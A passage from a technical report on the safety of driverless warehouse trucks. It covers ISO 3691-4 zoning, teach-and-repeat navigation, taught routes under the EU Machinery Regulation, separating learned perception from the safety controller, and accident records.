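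EN 1525 had only restricted zones and hazard zones, and TÜV Rheinland notes that it defined their requirements, such as truck speed, less clearly than ISO 3691-4 does. Evolis, the French trade association that led the ISO expert group for the current edition, points out in its technical note *NF EN ISO 3691-4 : 2023 Chariots de manutention* (2023) that the zoning is specific to each installation. A truck maker therefore can't classify the zones before it knows the building.

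The annex ties a truck's speed to the clearance around it. The cases below come from TÜV Rheinland's extract and an example by Pilz, both based on the 2020 edition.

| Situation | Zone | Maximum speed | Warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 500 mm free on both sides and ahead, personnel detection active | Operating zone | Rated speed | No extra ones |
| The same clearances, personnel detection switched off | Operating hazard zone | 0.3 m/s | Floor marking or extra warnings |
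| 100 to 500 mm between truck and wall, personnel detection active | Operating hazard zone | 1.2 m/s | Extra warnings and signs |

Most people can stand still and let the truck pass if they have half a meter of clearance, but with 200 mm they can't, so the truck has to be slow enough for them to get away. Speed limits also shorten the braking distance. According to AUVA's *Fahrerlose Transportsysteme und mobile Roboter* (2023), a guide from the Austrian workers' accident insurer, trucks commonly travel at up to about 2 m/s and brake gently, at around 0.5 m/s². At that deceleration, braking alone takes 4 m from 2 m/s, 1.44 m from 1.2 m/s, and 9 cm from 0.3 m/s.

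Trucks sometimes have to switch off their personnel detection (muting), for example when they enter a narrow rack aisle or dock at a conveyor, because they would otherwise stop for the rack or conveyor. AUVA explains that the truck's position at such a point must be secured to PL d, because a truck that muted its scanner in the wrong place would drive through an open aisle without protection. The position estimate used for steering may therefore not meet this requirement.

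Annex A also sets distances to walkways, workplaces, machines and other vehicles. These distances take up floor space, and AUVA warns planners that a driverless truck needs room where a forklift driver could go right up to the wall. Pilz says the project team must therefore choose between declaring several operating hazard zones, with lower speeds there, and letting trucks run at full speed but stop whenever something blocks the way.

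The draft third edition reorganizes these rules. According to the table of contents in DIN's *Flurförderzeuge* (2026), the German issue of the draft, Annex A becomes a set of requirements for integrating trucks into a site. It has headings on pedestrian traffic, floors, objects likely to be in the path and truck behavior during a building alarm. Very narrow aisles have a separate zone. A new Annex J offers an alternative way to demonstrate PL b when a truck manages its clearances by determining its position, and includes headings on map errors and checking the clearances. The public enquiry on the draft ran until 9 September 2026, so these provisions may still change.

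### Commissioning and the division of duties

Commissioning means checking a truck system at the site before it goes into service. ISO 3691-4 covers it in the clause on information for use, along with the instruction handbook and the markings. According to Pilz, the information the manufacturer provides for the application includes floor conditions, warnings and a stopping-distance test, since the site may have less grip than the manufacturer's floor.

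Other site checks cover conditions that no one could test at the factory. Pilz lists objects that the truck's sensors can't detect, corners from which people can step into its path, and places where a stopped truck would block an emergency exit. It also notes that a truck's design may not suit the customer's site. AUVA recommends measuring radio coverage at the start of commissioning, since a truck stops when it loses contact with the fleet controller.

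A route involves more than its geometry, as fire doors show. In the arrangement AUVA describes, the door normally stands open, and the fleet controller checks the door's "open" signal before it lets a truck enter. After a fire alarm, the door stays open, typically for about 20 seconds, so that a truck already in the doorway can leave. It then closes regardless of what is in the way. A line through the doorway on a map includes none of this, so an engineer has to add the check to the route and connect it to the door.

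The American standard B56.5 assigns some duties to users and others to manufacturers and system suppliers, according to ANSI's outline of its parts. Weekly Safety, a workplace safety publisher, reproduces definitions from the 2019 edition that are close to those in ISO 3691-4. A guidepath is "an intended path for the AGV", and a hazard zone is an area where the guidepath has inadequate clearance. Weekly Safety recommends clearly marking the aisles that vehicles use and putting alarms and mirrors at blind corners. Whoever runs the building has to maintain these measures, because the supplier isn't there after installation to repaint worn lines or move pallets away from mirrors.

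This division works well as long as the supplier lays out the route and the user then operates the truck on it. A user who can teach the truck new routes takes over part of the system design after the supplier has left.

### How a truck repeats a taught route

In teach-and-repeat navigation, a person drives or leads the truck along a route once, and the truck then repeats it alone. This method needs no wire, tape or reflectors, and no one has to draw the route on a computer. Seegrid, an American manufacturer, built its early tow tractors and pallet trucks around this method, using stereo cameras to record the surroundings while a worker drove. Brain Corp, a software company in San Diego, uses it for floor-cleaning machines, which a store employee drives along the cleaning route once.

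During the teaching drive, the truck stores a series of poses, each with a position and a heading. With each pose it stores landmarks, which are points it can find again, such as the corner of a sign or the edge of a column. It records each landmark's appearance and its position relative to the truck.

The truck needs the landmarks because it can't repeat a route by counting wheel turns alone. Errors accumulate in position estimates based on wheel turns and similar motion measurements (odometry). If the truck's heading is wrong by one degree, it will be 52 cm off course after 30 m, which is more than the clearance in an ordinary operating zone.

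When the truck repeats the route, it therefore goes through a cycle many times a second. It first estimates its pose by odometry. It then looks in the current camera image for the landmarks stored near that pose, discards matches that are inconsistent with the others, and calculates the pose that best explains the remaining ones. This gives it a sideways error *e* and a heading error *φ* relative to the taught path, and it steers to reduce both. A simple steering rule is

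κ = κ₀ − k₁e − k₂φ

where *κ* is the curvature that the truck steers, *κ₀* is the curvature of the taught path at this point, and *k₁* and *k₂* determine how strongly the truck corrects each error. If the truck is to the left of the path and pointing further left, both errors are positive and the rule makes it steer more to the right.

Furgale and Barfoot (2010), in *Visual teach and repeat for long-range rover autonomy*, tested such a system on a rover whose only sensor was a stereo camera. The rover stored the route as a chain of small overlapping maps, each accurate on its own, rather than as one accurate map of the whole area. It covered more than 32 km in a city and in the Canadian High Arctic, 99.6% of it autonomously, in runs of between 45 m and 3.2 km. The chain of small maps makes long routes practical, but it also means that an assessor can't necessarily lay the stored route over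 a floor plan to measure its distance from a rack.

Krajník and colleagues (2010) used an even simpler method in *Simple yet stable bearing-only navigation*. Their robot used its camera only to correct its heading and relied on odometry for the distance traveled. They argued mathematically that the position error stays bounded on a closed route made of straight segments, and in experiments the average error was below 0.3 m on routes of more than 1 km. That is remarkable for one ordinary camera, but an error of 0.3 m would use up more than half of a 500 mm clearance. To assess clearance, an assessor needs the largest deviation anywhere on the route, which is greater than the average. An industrial truck that picks up pallets also has to be more accurate than this robot, at least near the pallets.

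Many mobile robots use laser scans instead of camera images, and AUVA stresses that their maps should clearly mark the elements that can't move. A truck that relies on the outline of a pallet stack may lose its position if someone removes the stack. This is fairly harmless if the truck detects the loss and stops. A false match is more dangerous. Rack bays look much alike, so a truck could match its scan to the wrong bay and calculate an incorrect position with high confidence.

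### Three kinds of learning from demonstration

"Learning from demonstration" can mean at least three things: replaying a stored path, replaying it with local detours, or running a trained policy. All three begin with a person showing a machine what to do, but an assessor has very different things to inspect in each case.

A truck that replays a stored path learns only that route. The assessor can have it drive the route with its widest load, measure the clearance at every narrow point and repeat the run to see how far the truck strays. The result holds for later runs as long as the file, the software and the building stay the same. Teaching the truck a second route does not change the first. For safety purposes, the stored path is not very different from a line an engineer has drawn, so the standards can treat it the same way.

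With local detours, the truck follows the stored path until something blocks it, then steers around the obstacle and returns to the path. The assessor can't list every possible path, because a pallet may stand anywhere, but can inspect the rules that limit a detour, such as how far the truck may leave the path and how close it may come to a wall. In the system AUVA illustrates, the robot keeps a predefined distance from the edges of scanned objects, and the fleet controller blocks areas that the robot must not enter. The assessor then has to check a corridor instead of a line. A truck 1 m wide with 0.5 m of clearance on each side needs a strip 2 m wide. If it may also swerve 1 m to either side, the strip becomes 4 m wide, which doubles the floor area to survey.

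A detour can also change the zone. In Pilz's example, a truck that steers around a person may end up between 100 and 500 mm from the wall. The wall side then has to be an operating hazard zone with a 1.2 m/s speed limit and warning signs. The team must decide this beforehand because the signs have to be in place before the truck takes the detour.

A trained policy is a model that turns sensor data into steering commands. Its developers train it on many demonstrations so that it can also drive in places without demonstrations. In *GNM* (2022), Shah, Sridhar and colleagues trained a single model on 60 hours of driving from six robots and used it to control robots that had contributed no data. Such a model contains no stored path to measure and no parameter that sets the minimum distance to a rack. An assessor can let it drive in many places and count how often it comes too close to a rack,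 but the count is weak evidence about how it will drive in an aisle unlike any of them. Retraining the model with more demonstrations may also change how it drives in aisles that it handled well before.

AUVA's guide shows how the same problem affects a risk assessment by comparing trucks with and without artificial intelligence (AI). The manufacturer of a conventional truck determines the area in which it moves and where it will meet people. If a truck uses AI to choose its routes and speeds, its movement varies within a given boundary, and its encounters with people there are undetermined. The additional risks include higher speed, sudden changes of direction and driving without enough free space.

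An assessor can still check the boundary itself. If the fleet controller blocks an area and an independent safety controller limits the speed, these limits hold whichever model is steering, provided the model can't change them. The policy can still choose a poor path inside the boundary, so the boundary has to be drawn where even the worst path is acceptable. In a crowded warehouse, that may leave the policy little space.

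### Taught routes in the standards

None of the headings and definitions in ISO 3691-4:2023 mentions a taught route. Its general definitions of a path and an operating zone still cover one, because they don't depend on whether an engineer, a planning program or a worker at the tiller determined where the truck goes. The definition of a guidepath in B56.5 is just as general and includes an intended path that a worker demonstrated.

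The 2026 draft's table of contents has no heading on teaching routes either. Annex J comes closest, since map errors and clearance checks are among the most important concerns for a taught route.

However, the fuller scope text in BSI's *Industrial trucks. Safety requirements and verification. Part 4* lists "self-evolving behaviour or logic (e.g, artificial intelligence)" among the hazards that the draft does not cover. The summary in the Estonian catalogue omits this exclusion. The BSI text also explains that a truck's level of autonomy means its type of navigation, so the draft covers trucks regardless of how they navigate. It would seem to cover a stored path that never changes, but not a policy that keeps learning from new demonstrations. A frozen policy could be covered or excluded, because "self-evolving behaviour or logic" has no definition.

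### A shortcut beside a rack

Suppose a warehouse's trucks drive around the end of a long row of racks, with 600 mm of clearance on each side. During a busy shift, an operator switches an empty truck to manual mode and teaches it a shortcut through a gap between a rack and a packing machine. The gap is 1.8 m wide and the truck is 1.0 m wide. To avoid hitting the machine, the operator leaves 600 mm on that side, which leaves 200 mm beside the rack. The truck stores the path and from then on repeats it at 1.5 m/s.

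The clearance that matters is smaller than the one the operator drove. If *c* is the clearance in use, *c₀* the clearance during teaching, *o* the overhang of the load and *e* the largest deviation when the truck repeats the path, then

c = c₀ − o − e

If pallets stick out by 100 mm on each side and the truck deviates by up to 50 mm, only 50 mm remain beside the rack and 450 mm on the machine side, so the truck no longer has half a meter on either side. Even unloaded, with 200 mm of clearance, the truck would need an operating hazard zone, a speed limit of 1.2 m/s and warning signs if the rack counts as a wall. The table in Annex A refers to continuous, fixed, closed structures. An assessor would have to decide whether an open pallet rack is one, but the gap between a load and a steel upright is too narrow for a person's chest, just as it would be beside a wall.

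If a worker steps into an empty floor-level bay to reach a carton, their feet are behind the upright and outside the protective field, so the truck keeps going. If the worker steps back as the truck passes, the load can pin them against the upright. The truck may also clip the rack and bring goods down. Blaise (2026), of the French occupational safety institute INRS, warns that these machines can hit obstacles that then fall on someone.

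| Check | Would it catch the shortcut? |
|---|---|
| Type examination of the scanner | No, it concerns only the scanner |
| The manufacturer's braking and detection tests | No, the truck still detects and brakes as it should |
| The original commissioning | No, the shortcut did not exist yet |
| Personnel detection in daily use | Only by chance, if the protective field is wide enough to touch the rack |
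| A minimum distance in the navigation software | Yes, if it applies to taught paths and allows for the load |
| Routine inspection of the truck | No, nothing on the truck is broken |
| A log of configuration changes | Only if someone reads it and goes to look |
| A loaded trial run with measurements on the floor | Yes |

AUVA notes that personnel detection may be switched off in manual mode because the driver is watching. The truck can therefore pass the rack during teaching without the scanner stopping it, and the operator may take the smooth drive as proof that the route is fine. If the protective field is wide, the truck will stop at the rack on its first automatic run and someone will investigate. There is some danger that they will solve the problem by selecting a narrower field.

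Routine inspections look for other kinds of fault. AUVA's *Checkliste Fahrerlose Transportsysteme (FTS)*, a form for workplace risk assessments, includes questions about whether the truck has a CE mark and instructions, and whether its scanners, brakes, lights, warning devices and emergency stops work. The truck on the shortcut could pass all of these checks. Austrian law also requires an inspection at least once per calendar year, but even an inspector who measured the gap might do so eleven months after the operator taught the route.

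The two checks that reliably catch the shortcut both treat a new route as a new installation. The software check is quicker and can run when no safety engineer is on site, but it depends on the map. A flat laser scan at ankle height records a rack's uprights but not a pallet that sticks out higher up, so the software may accept a gap that is too narrow. It also can't detect that the shortcut leads through a fire door or past the exit of a break room unless someone has marked these places. A person with a tape measure can notice all of these problems. A practical arrangement is for the software to reject bad routes immediately and for the others to stay disabled until an authorized person has watched a loaded run and approved them.

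### Who is responsible for a badly taught route

Legal responsibility for the shortcut falls mainly on the companies involved rather than on the operator who taught it. Schmersal, which makes safety switches, says machinery law sets the manufacturer's duties and workplace safety law sets those of the company that runs the trucks. Pilz also says the end user is responsible for keeping the workplace safe while the system is in use, which may include training, administrative rules and regular validation.

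On this basis, the employer is responsible for the shortcut, because it allowed trucks to drive where there was too little room and let an operator change the route without anyone checking the change. According to AUVA, Austrian rules require employers to take suitable measures against vehicles hitting workers. They also require anyone who drives such a truck manually to be at least 18 and to have an in-house driving permit and instruction, and access to manual mode needs a key or password. These conditions make it likely that the driver can handle the truck, but they do not show that the driver can judge whether a route leaves enough room for a loaded truck that passes two hundred times a day.

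The manufacturer can't leave clearance on taught routes entirely to its customer. The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires control systems to be designed so that reasonably foreseeable human errors during operation don't lead to hazardous situations. It is easily foreseeable that an operator in a hurry will drive too close to a rack. A handbook instruction to leave 500 mm of clearance is a weak defense if the truck accepts the path without checking it.

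The Regulation transfers the manufacturer's obligations to anyone who makes a substantial modification to a machine, but it defines this narrowly. The change must be one that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, and it must create a new hazard or increase a risk. It must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the existing safety control system, or additional measures for stability or strength. When a customer teaches a route with a function that the manufacturer sells for this purpose, the change is hardly unforeseen. A customer who bypassed the software's minimum distance and then needed extra scanners to make the aisle safe could have made a substantial modification.

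The employer can therefore be at fault for the aisle, and the manufacturer can be at fault in the same accident for a teaching function that accepted it. An integrator that set up the system is also partly at fault if it let everyone who knows the manual-mode password use the teaching function.

### What the Machinery Regulation forbids

Annex III of the Regulation directly addresses changes by operators. Section 1.2.1, on the safety and reliability of control systems, opens with a list of requirements for the design of every control system. Under point (d) of this list, the manufacturer must establish the limits of the safety functions as part of its risk assessment, and "no modifications are allowed to the settings or rules" generated by the machine or by operators where they could lead to hazardous situations, "including during the machinery or related product learning phase". The corresponding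 section of the 2006 Directive has no such point.

Point (d) allows learning but bars changes that could be hazardous, so a manufacturer may offer a teaching function if whatever an operator teaches stays within safe limits. Because the requirement concerns how the control system is designed and constructed, the manufacturer has to build these limits into the truck and cannot rely on telling operators not to teach dangerous routes.

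It is less clear whether a taught route counts as a "setting or rule", since the Regulation defines neither word. On a narrow reading, it doesn't. Point (d) starts with the limits of safety functions, so the ban on modifications could refer only to the settings of those functions. The shortcut changes where the truck drives, but not the length of the protective field or the speed at which the controller switches fields.

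A broader reading is more convincing. The third list in section 1.2.1 repeats the ban in point (c) without mentioning safety functions, and requires the control system to prevent such modifications. If the ban covered only the settings of safety functions, it is hard to see why the legislators would have repeated it separately. In point (d), "generated by" could refer to the settings or to the modifications, but a comma in point (c) makes it fairly clear that the machine or the operator generates the modifications. An operator who adds a route to the truck's stored routes, along with the speed for each section, modifies the truck's settings in any ordinary sense of the word.

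Taken literally, the broad reading would cover almost any new route, because a route could become hazardous if someone later put a workbench next to it. A manufacturer can't rule that out, and the Regulation elsewhere ties its requirements to intended use and foreseeable misuse. A workable interpretation is that the truck must refuse or restrict a taught route whenever the risk assessment shows that it would be hazardous in foreseeable conditions. In the rack example, the truck could reject the path, limit it to 1.2 m/s and request warning signs, or hold it until an authorized person approves it. A truck that stored the path and ran it at 1.5 m/s without any of these measures would not comply.

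The ban covers all machinery, so a manufacturer can't avoid it by arguing that replaying a path involves no artificial intelligence. The separate duty to keep a machine inside its defined task and movement space applies only to systems with self-evolving behaviour. Point (d) and its counterpart in the third list are therefore the most specific rules for the simplest form of teaching.

The standards also give a manufacturer limited help. In an excerpt from the Slovak edition of ISO 3691-4, published by the Slovak standards office, ÚNMS SR, the annex that links the standard to EU law matches the section on control systems to the clauses on braking, speed control, load handling, steering, protective devices, operating modes and safety-related control parts. The list does not include Annex A or the subclause on commissioning. The Regulation also requires machines to collect evidence of changes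 to their software or configuration, which would help an investigator find out who taught a route and when. This requirement is in the Regulation's section on protection against corruption, a hazard that BSI's text of the draft standard also excludes. A manufacturer of teachable trucks will have to work out for itself how to meet these requirements and show how in the technical file.

### Cleaning robots among shoppers

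A robotic floor scrubber in a supermarket can use the same teach-and-repeat method as a warehouse truck. An employee drives it along the aisles, and it later repeats the route and steers around shopping carts. But ISO 3691-4 does not cover the scrubber, because it doesn't transport loads and a supermarket during opening hours is a public zone. BSI's text of the draft is more explicit about this limit than the current edition. It describes a driverless truck as a machine for handling loads in an industrial environment.

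Other standards apply here. ISO 3691-4 refers readers to ISO 13482 for personal care robots, and IEC 63327 covers automatic floor-cleaning machines for commercial use. A scrubber's maker therefore can't cite compliance with ISO 3691-4 as evidence that the machine is safe among shoppers, even if it uses the same scanner and navigation software as a certified truck.

DGUV, the umbrella organization of the German accident insurers, assumes that technical and organizational measures are better able to prevent harm on restricted company premises than in public road traffic. A supermarket falls between the two, because its manager can keep the aisles clear and run the scrubber at night but can't train the customers. An operating hazard zone in a warehouse works partly because the workers know what the floor marking means, which a four-year-old crouching behind a supermarket display would not.

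The hours of operation can matter more than the machine. If the scrubber runs only after closing, the only people present are employees, whom the store can instruct. This resembles a factory, although ISO 3691-4 still doesn't apply because the machine carries no load. If the manager then runs the same taught route at noon, the clearances on the map stay the same, but uninstructed people are now walking through them. Checking the stored path would not reveal this change, so the approval of a taught route should also state when the machine may run it.

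## Learned perception kept outside the safety function

A truck maker can use a trained model without proving that the model never misses a person. Usually, learned perception and planning software determines where the truck goes, while a separate safety system can stop the truck regardless of the software's output. The scanner, its protective fields and the brakes work as they do on a truck without learned software. A model error may delay the truck or send it on a detour, but the truck stays safe as long as the safety system covers the hazard the error creates.

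### Two signal paths

On such a truck, a camera sends images to a computer, where a trained model marks people, pallets and free floor. A planner combines these marks with the map and picks a path and a speed. The vehicle controller converts the path and speed into wheel speeds and steering angles, which it sends to the drive.

A second path starts at the safety scanner and bypasses all of this. In the arrangement that AUVA describes, each truck has a safety controller in addition to its ordinary one. Safety scanners and emergency stop buttons connect to its inputs, and the drives, brakes and warning signals connect to its outputs. If *u* is the speed the planner requests and *s* is the highest speed the safety controller currently permits, the truck may drive at no more than

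v = min(u, s)

When someone enters the protective field, *s* drops to zero and the truck brakes, even if the planner still outputs 1.5 m/s. The proof covers only the scanner, a fairly small program and the brakes, so an assessor who has verified *s* doesn't need to know how the model computed *u*, even if the model has millions of parameters.

Steering is harder to limit in this way, because turning left is not more cautious than turning right. If the planner makes the truck swerve, the truck heads for floor outside the straight-ahead field. The safety controller therefore has to take its own measurement of the steering angle and select a field that covers the curve, or stop the truck if no field fits.

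The German accident insurers' *General Principles for Assessing the Safety of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (DGUV, 2021) call the component that makes the final decision the "decision-maker" and require it to be safe. This component should preferably be a technical controller rather than a person. If the risk becomes unacceptable, the decision-maker can put the machine into a restricted mode or a predefined state, or shut it down.

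### What independence requires

Two controllers in separate housings can still fail together if one depends on the other's data. Suppose the safety controller takes the truck's speed from the planner's position estimate, which saves the cost of separate wheel sensors. The planner confuses two similar rack bays and reports 0.3 m/s while the truck is moving at 1.5 m/s. The safety controller then selects a protective field only 0.3 m long. The truck covers that distance in 0.2 s, so if it takes 0.3 s to respond, it hits a person at the edge of the field before it starts to brake. The safety controller has followed its program correctly, but the planner's error has made the field too short. Independence therefore requires separate sensors for every input the safety controller uses, including the truck's motion.

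AUVA notes that modern safety sensors can also help a truck determine its position, so one scanner may serve both the safety function and navigation. The scanner can pass its distance measurements to the navigation software, provided that the software can't change the scanner's settings or delay its stop signal.

The logic has to be separate too. DGUV requires the safety-related parts of the control system to take priority over process control, including AI, and to be protected against manipulation, "whether through AI or external access". A planner that could overwrite the field settings or the speed limit would violate this principle.

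Finally, the safety controller must be able to stop the truck without the planner. If it could only send the planner a braking request, the truck would keep driving after the planner crashed. If the controller is connected directly to the drives, and the brakes engage when they lose power, it can stop the truck by switching off a signal. The controller and planner can even share a battery, because the truck stops if the battery goes flat.

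### More caution, never less

Under this separation, a learned component may make the truck more cautious but never less. It may slow the truck down, keep it farther from a wall or stop it, but it may not make the truck do anything the safety system would otherwise have prevented. To apply this rule, an engineer can assume the model gives the worst possible output at the worst possible moment and check whether the truck still meets every requirement.

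A camera that slows the truck near people passes this test. If it misses someone, the truck continues at 1.5 m/s and the scanner stops it, as it would without the camera. The camera fails the test if the manufacturer relies on it elsewhere. For example, if the manufacturer makes the protective field long enough only for 0.8 m/s, assuming the camera will always slow the truck near people, the camera has become part of personnel detection.

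A camera that lets the truck speed up when an aisle looks empty may pass or fail, depending on how fast it lets the truck go. Suppose the scanner and the site are suitable for 1.5 m/s, and the planner normally drives at 0.8 m/s to avoid startling people. Speeding up to 1.5 m/s in an empty aisle is fine, because the truck could safely have driven at that speed all along. Now suppose the protective field is 3 m long and the truck brakes at 0.5 m/s² after a response time of 0.3 s. It needs 1.8 m to stop from 1.2 m/s but 4.6 m from 2 m/s. If the same camera overlooks a person and raises the speed to 2 m/s, the scanner triggers at 3 m and the truck still reaches the person at almost 1.3 m/s.

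Letting a learned camera shrink the protective field near a pallet fails the test, because the model could mistake a crouching worker for a pallet, or recognize the pallet correctly and overlook the worker beside it. The truck still has to get close to the pallet, so the camera can request a smaller field, which the safety controller can grant only if its own evidence is sufficient, such as a low measured speed and a position secured to the required performance level. If the model is wrong about the pallet, the controller refuses the request or grants it only where a conventional truck would also have been allowed to shrink its field. The camera can still guide the forks into the pallet's openings.

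A learned model is not outside the safety function if it can cancel stops that the scanner has triggered. This also rules out the most tempting use, a camera that tells people from objects so that the truck no longer stops for every carton. If each of 1,000 trucks detects a person in its protective field twenty times a day, and the model mistakes one person in 10,000 for an object, then on average twice a day a truck would drive on toward someone its scanner had detected.

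Driver aids on forklifts already filter objects in this way. Netzwerk Baumaschinen NRMM CV's *Personen-/Objektdetektion, Warnung in Gefahrenbereichen* (2026), a German guide to collision warning systems, describes cameras that ignore classes of object they haven't learned, such as signs and racks, to reduce false alarms. The driver can still see the rack and brake. On a driverless truck, the filter would have to work outside the protective field. For example, the planner could recognize a carton ten meters ahead and steer around it early, so that the carton never enters the field. This would avoid many needless stops, and the truck would still stop for anything that did enter the field.

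Stopping a truck as a precaution can also cause harm. A sudden stop can throw a load off the forks, and a truck that stops in front of an emergency exit blocks it. GS-BAU-70, a German test principle for assistance systems, therefore doesn't allow them to create new hazards, as Beckers explains in *Einsatz von KI im Maschinenschutz* (2025). A learned component that may request a stop still needs limits on how hard the truck brakes and where it waits.

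### Why DGUV gives assistance systems no credit

DGUV's second principle is that an AI assistance system supports people but "cannot be rated as a safety function". DGUV's reason is that such systems usually don't meet the requirements of safety standards such as ISO 13849-1. The principle is close to a definition, since a system that met all those requirements could be a safety function.

Its other principles give stronger reasons. In 2021, the three main standards for safety-related control systems, ISO 13849-1, IEC 62061 and IEC 61508, had no specific requirements for AI, so an assessor had no agreed criteria for a trained network. Deep networks are also usually too complex for an assessor to understand, so the assessor must test them as black boxes. People look so different from one another that developers can't fully specify in advance what a detector will have to recognize.

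Beckers adds that a small change in conditions can sometimes have a large effect on a network's decision, even though the calculation is deterministic. Passing a test with one image is therefore weak evidence that the network will handle a slightly darker one, and no one can test every situation. Beckers still considered a rigorous safety proof difficult in 2025, although a first technical report on functional safety and AI, ISO/IEC TR 5469, had appeared in 2024. DGUV prefers conventional technology wherever it can do the job, but says this position must be revised or dropped as technology advances.

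An uncertified aid may still prevent injuries, as Beckers argues in DGUV's own magazine. Assistance functions formally contribute nothing to the required risk reduction, so manufacturers may use them only in addition to existing safeguards. For the same reason, manufacturers can benefit from AI now without a rigorous proof. Suppose ten workers a year are hurt by robots in a large fleet because they lean over the scan plane, and a camera would prevent seven of these injuries. Seven fewer people would be hurt each year, even if nobody could prove that figure to the standard required of a safety function.

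The two positions are compatible. DGUV doesn't let a manufacturer use the camera to justify a higher speed or a narrower aisle. Some buyers will therefore do without the camera, because they would pay for it and get neither. But if manufacturers could use an unproven camera to justify higher speeds, the faster trucks might cause as many injuries as the camera prevented.

DGUV's concept of assistance fits a forklift better than a driverless truck. GS-BAU-70 defines an assistance system as one that supports the user in operating a machine, and DGUV wants the operator always to be able to take full control. If the camera misses a pedestrian, a forklift driver may still notice them, but a driverless truck has only the scanner to detect them.

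### What the separation misses

The safety controller protects people only from dangers that make it lower *s* in the formula above. If the scanner can't detect a danger, *s* stays high and the controller doesn't correct the learned planner's mistakes. A scanner that covers only a flat plane near the floor misses several kinds of danger.

| Danger | Why the truck keeps moving | Possible protection |
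|---|---|---|
| A load or beam overhanging the path | The beam of the scanner passes underneath | A 3D sensor or a second scanner at another height |
| Raised forks coming down on someone | The person is under the forks, outside the field | A manual restart, or a sensor that covers the space under the forks |
| The edge of a loading dock | The laser passes over the edge and finds nothing in the way | A curb, or a sensor that points at the floor |
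| Someone leaning out of a rack | The person's body is above the scan plane | A 3D sensor, or a lower speed in that aisle |
| A hand flat on the floor | The hand is below the scan plane | A guard or bumper close to the floor |

The loading dock is the clearest example of an error that the scanner can't correct. If the planner classifies the dark gap beyond the edge as floor, it will send the truck over the edge, and the scanner won't stop the truck because it detects nothing in its protective field. Keeping the truck back from the edge requires a limit that doesn't rely on the planner or the horizontal scanner.

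3D sensors can close some of these gaps. AUVA considers 3D obstacle detection sensible where forklifts also drive, to prevent collisions with raised loads. The MHL News article *Let's Kill Future "Death by AGV" Stories* recommends 3D imaging sensors to detect objects on the ground or overhanging the path. It also reports that a NIST team was studying how to predict when people the safety sensor can't detect are heading toward the vehicle's path. A camera with learned perception is well suited to this because it could slow the vehicle before a person steps out from behind a rack.

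In these gaps, however, the learned camera may be the only protection for a worker leaning out of a rack, even if it meets the rule of added caution and the manufacturer lists it as an aid. The risk assessment has to show that the danger is acceptable with the camera switched off. If it isn't, the truck needs another safeguard, or the camera has to meet the requirements for a safety function.

### A death under raised forks

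A death in December 2015 shows that a working sensor can leave a person unprotected. According to the Washington State Department of Labor and Industries' *Fatality Narrative* (2018), a 45-year-old dock coordinator at a water bottling company died when the raised forks of a laser-guided driverless forklift came down on him.

Strips of plastic wrap often tore off the pallets and stuck to the forks. When a strip hung into the sensor's detection field, the truck stopped and sounded an alarm. The manual told workers to press the emergency stop before removing the plastic, after which the truck needed a manual reset. If they didn't, the truck resumed its task as soon as the field was clear. Investigators believe that the man reached for a strip without pressing the emergency stop, and was probably bending or kneeling under the forks, outside the sensor's field, so nothing kept the truck still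 once he removed the plastic.

The investigators don't mention a broken sensor or a learned component. Keeping a planner separate from the safety system would not have helped, because the safety system allowed the restart. A camera with learned perception covering the space under the forks could have blocked the restart, which would have counted as added caution. But it would have had to recognize a kneeling person, and the German guide to warning systems gives recognizing kneeling people as an example of a weakness developers may find during training. A simpler remedy is to require a manual restart after every stop of this kind, from a place where the worker can't be under the forks. This would take time, since employees said the plastic frequently triggered alarms.

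The official advice instead relied on people. CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* lists written procedures, training on the specific hazards, refresher courses and spot checks. These measures are worth having, but the truck already carried signs warning workers not to stand beneath the forks. DGUV's general preference for technical measures over organizational ones seems right here.

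### When workers rely on the aid

An aid can also make people less careful. If a truck has repeatedly slowed down for a worker, the worker may start stepping out without looking. BGHW (2026), the German accident insurer for trade and logistics, lists excessive reliance on assistance systems among the new hazards of AI. Such reliance matters because avoiding collisions with these vehicles still depends mainly on people, according to Fraunhofer's *How robots in warehouses operate safely and efficiently*.

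How much reliance it takes to cancel the benefit depends on how good the aid is. If workers step into danger *n* times a year and the aid works in a share *p* of these cases, the number of unprotected encounters is

n(1 − p)

An aid that works half the time loses its whole benefit if workers take twice as many risks, while one that works 95% of the time loses it only if they take twenty times as many. This assumes that the aid fails no more often when workers take the extra risks than it did before. If they grow careless mainly in dark corners, where the camera is weakest, a smaller increase in risk-taking is enough to cancel the benefit.

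DGUV's eighth principle addresses this problem by requiring that a system not suggest more safety than it provides. The manufacturer must also tell the operator the system's limits and display whether it is working. Beckers notes that people's expectations may also come from what they have heard about AI in general. With a driverless truck, pedestrians need this information, but they have never read the manual. Site training can tell them to act as if the camera weren't there. If the other safeguards are sufficient, occasional drives with the camera switched off could show them why.

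### The accident record

There is little official data on accidents with driverless trucks, and most of it is included in larger counts of robot accidents. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched the national census of fatal work injuries by keyword. Sanders, Sener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, studied severe injuries using reports from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, reviewed claims to the state's insurance system. Of those claims, 85% involved only medical care or at most seven days off work.

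| Records | All robots | Mobile robots |
|---|---|---|
| US deaths at work, 1992–2017 | 41 deaths | 7 deaths |
| US severe injury reports, 2015–2022 | 77 accidents | 23 accidents, 27 injuries |
| Ohio compensation claims, 2001–2020 | 1,076 claims | 64 claims |

The rows overlap in time and place, so they can't be added together. "Mobile robot" is also a wider category than driverless truck.

Layne found that 24 of the 41 deaths involved maintenance. The records described the type of work in 17 of these, and in 12 it was unjamming, troubleshooting or cleaning a sensor. Layne doesn't give these figures separately for mobile robots, but the death under the forks fits the pattern. So does a case from Ohio, in which an employee reached under an automated guided vehicle for a safety switch and had a hand run over by a wheel.

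In the mobile robot accidents that Sanders and colleagues examined, the injuries were mainly leg and foot fractures. A scanner at ankle height should detect legs and feet best, so the feet may have been beside or below the protective field, or the truck may have braked too late. Sanders and colleagues call for collision avoidance systems that detect individual limbs, and for more detailed accident reports. NIST also mentions accidents in which a vehicle's sensors did not detect nearby workers.

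None of these studies can measure the risk per hour of operating a driverless truck, because none has the number of trucks or hours. The Ohio count is too low because it omits most very large employers, which insure themselves and are probably the most likely to run large fleets. Robot claims in Ohio fell by 51% over the twenty years, but 87% of the claims involved robots fixed in place, so we can infer almost nothing about trucks from the fall. Layne warns that "robot" has no clear definition, which made cases hard to find.

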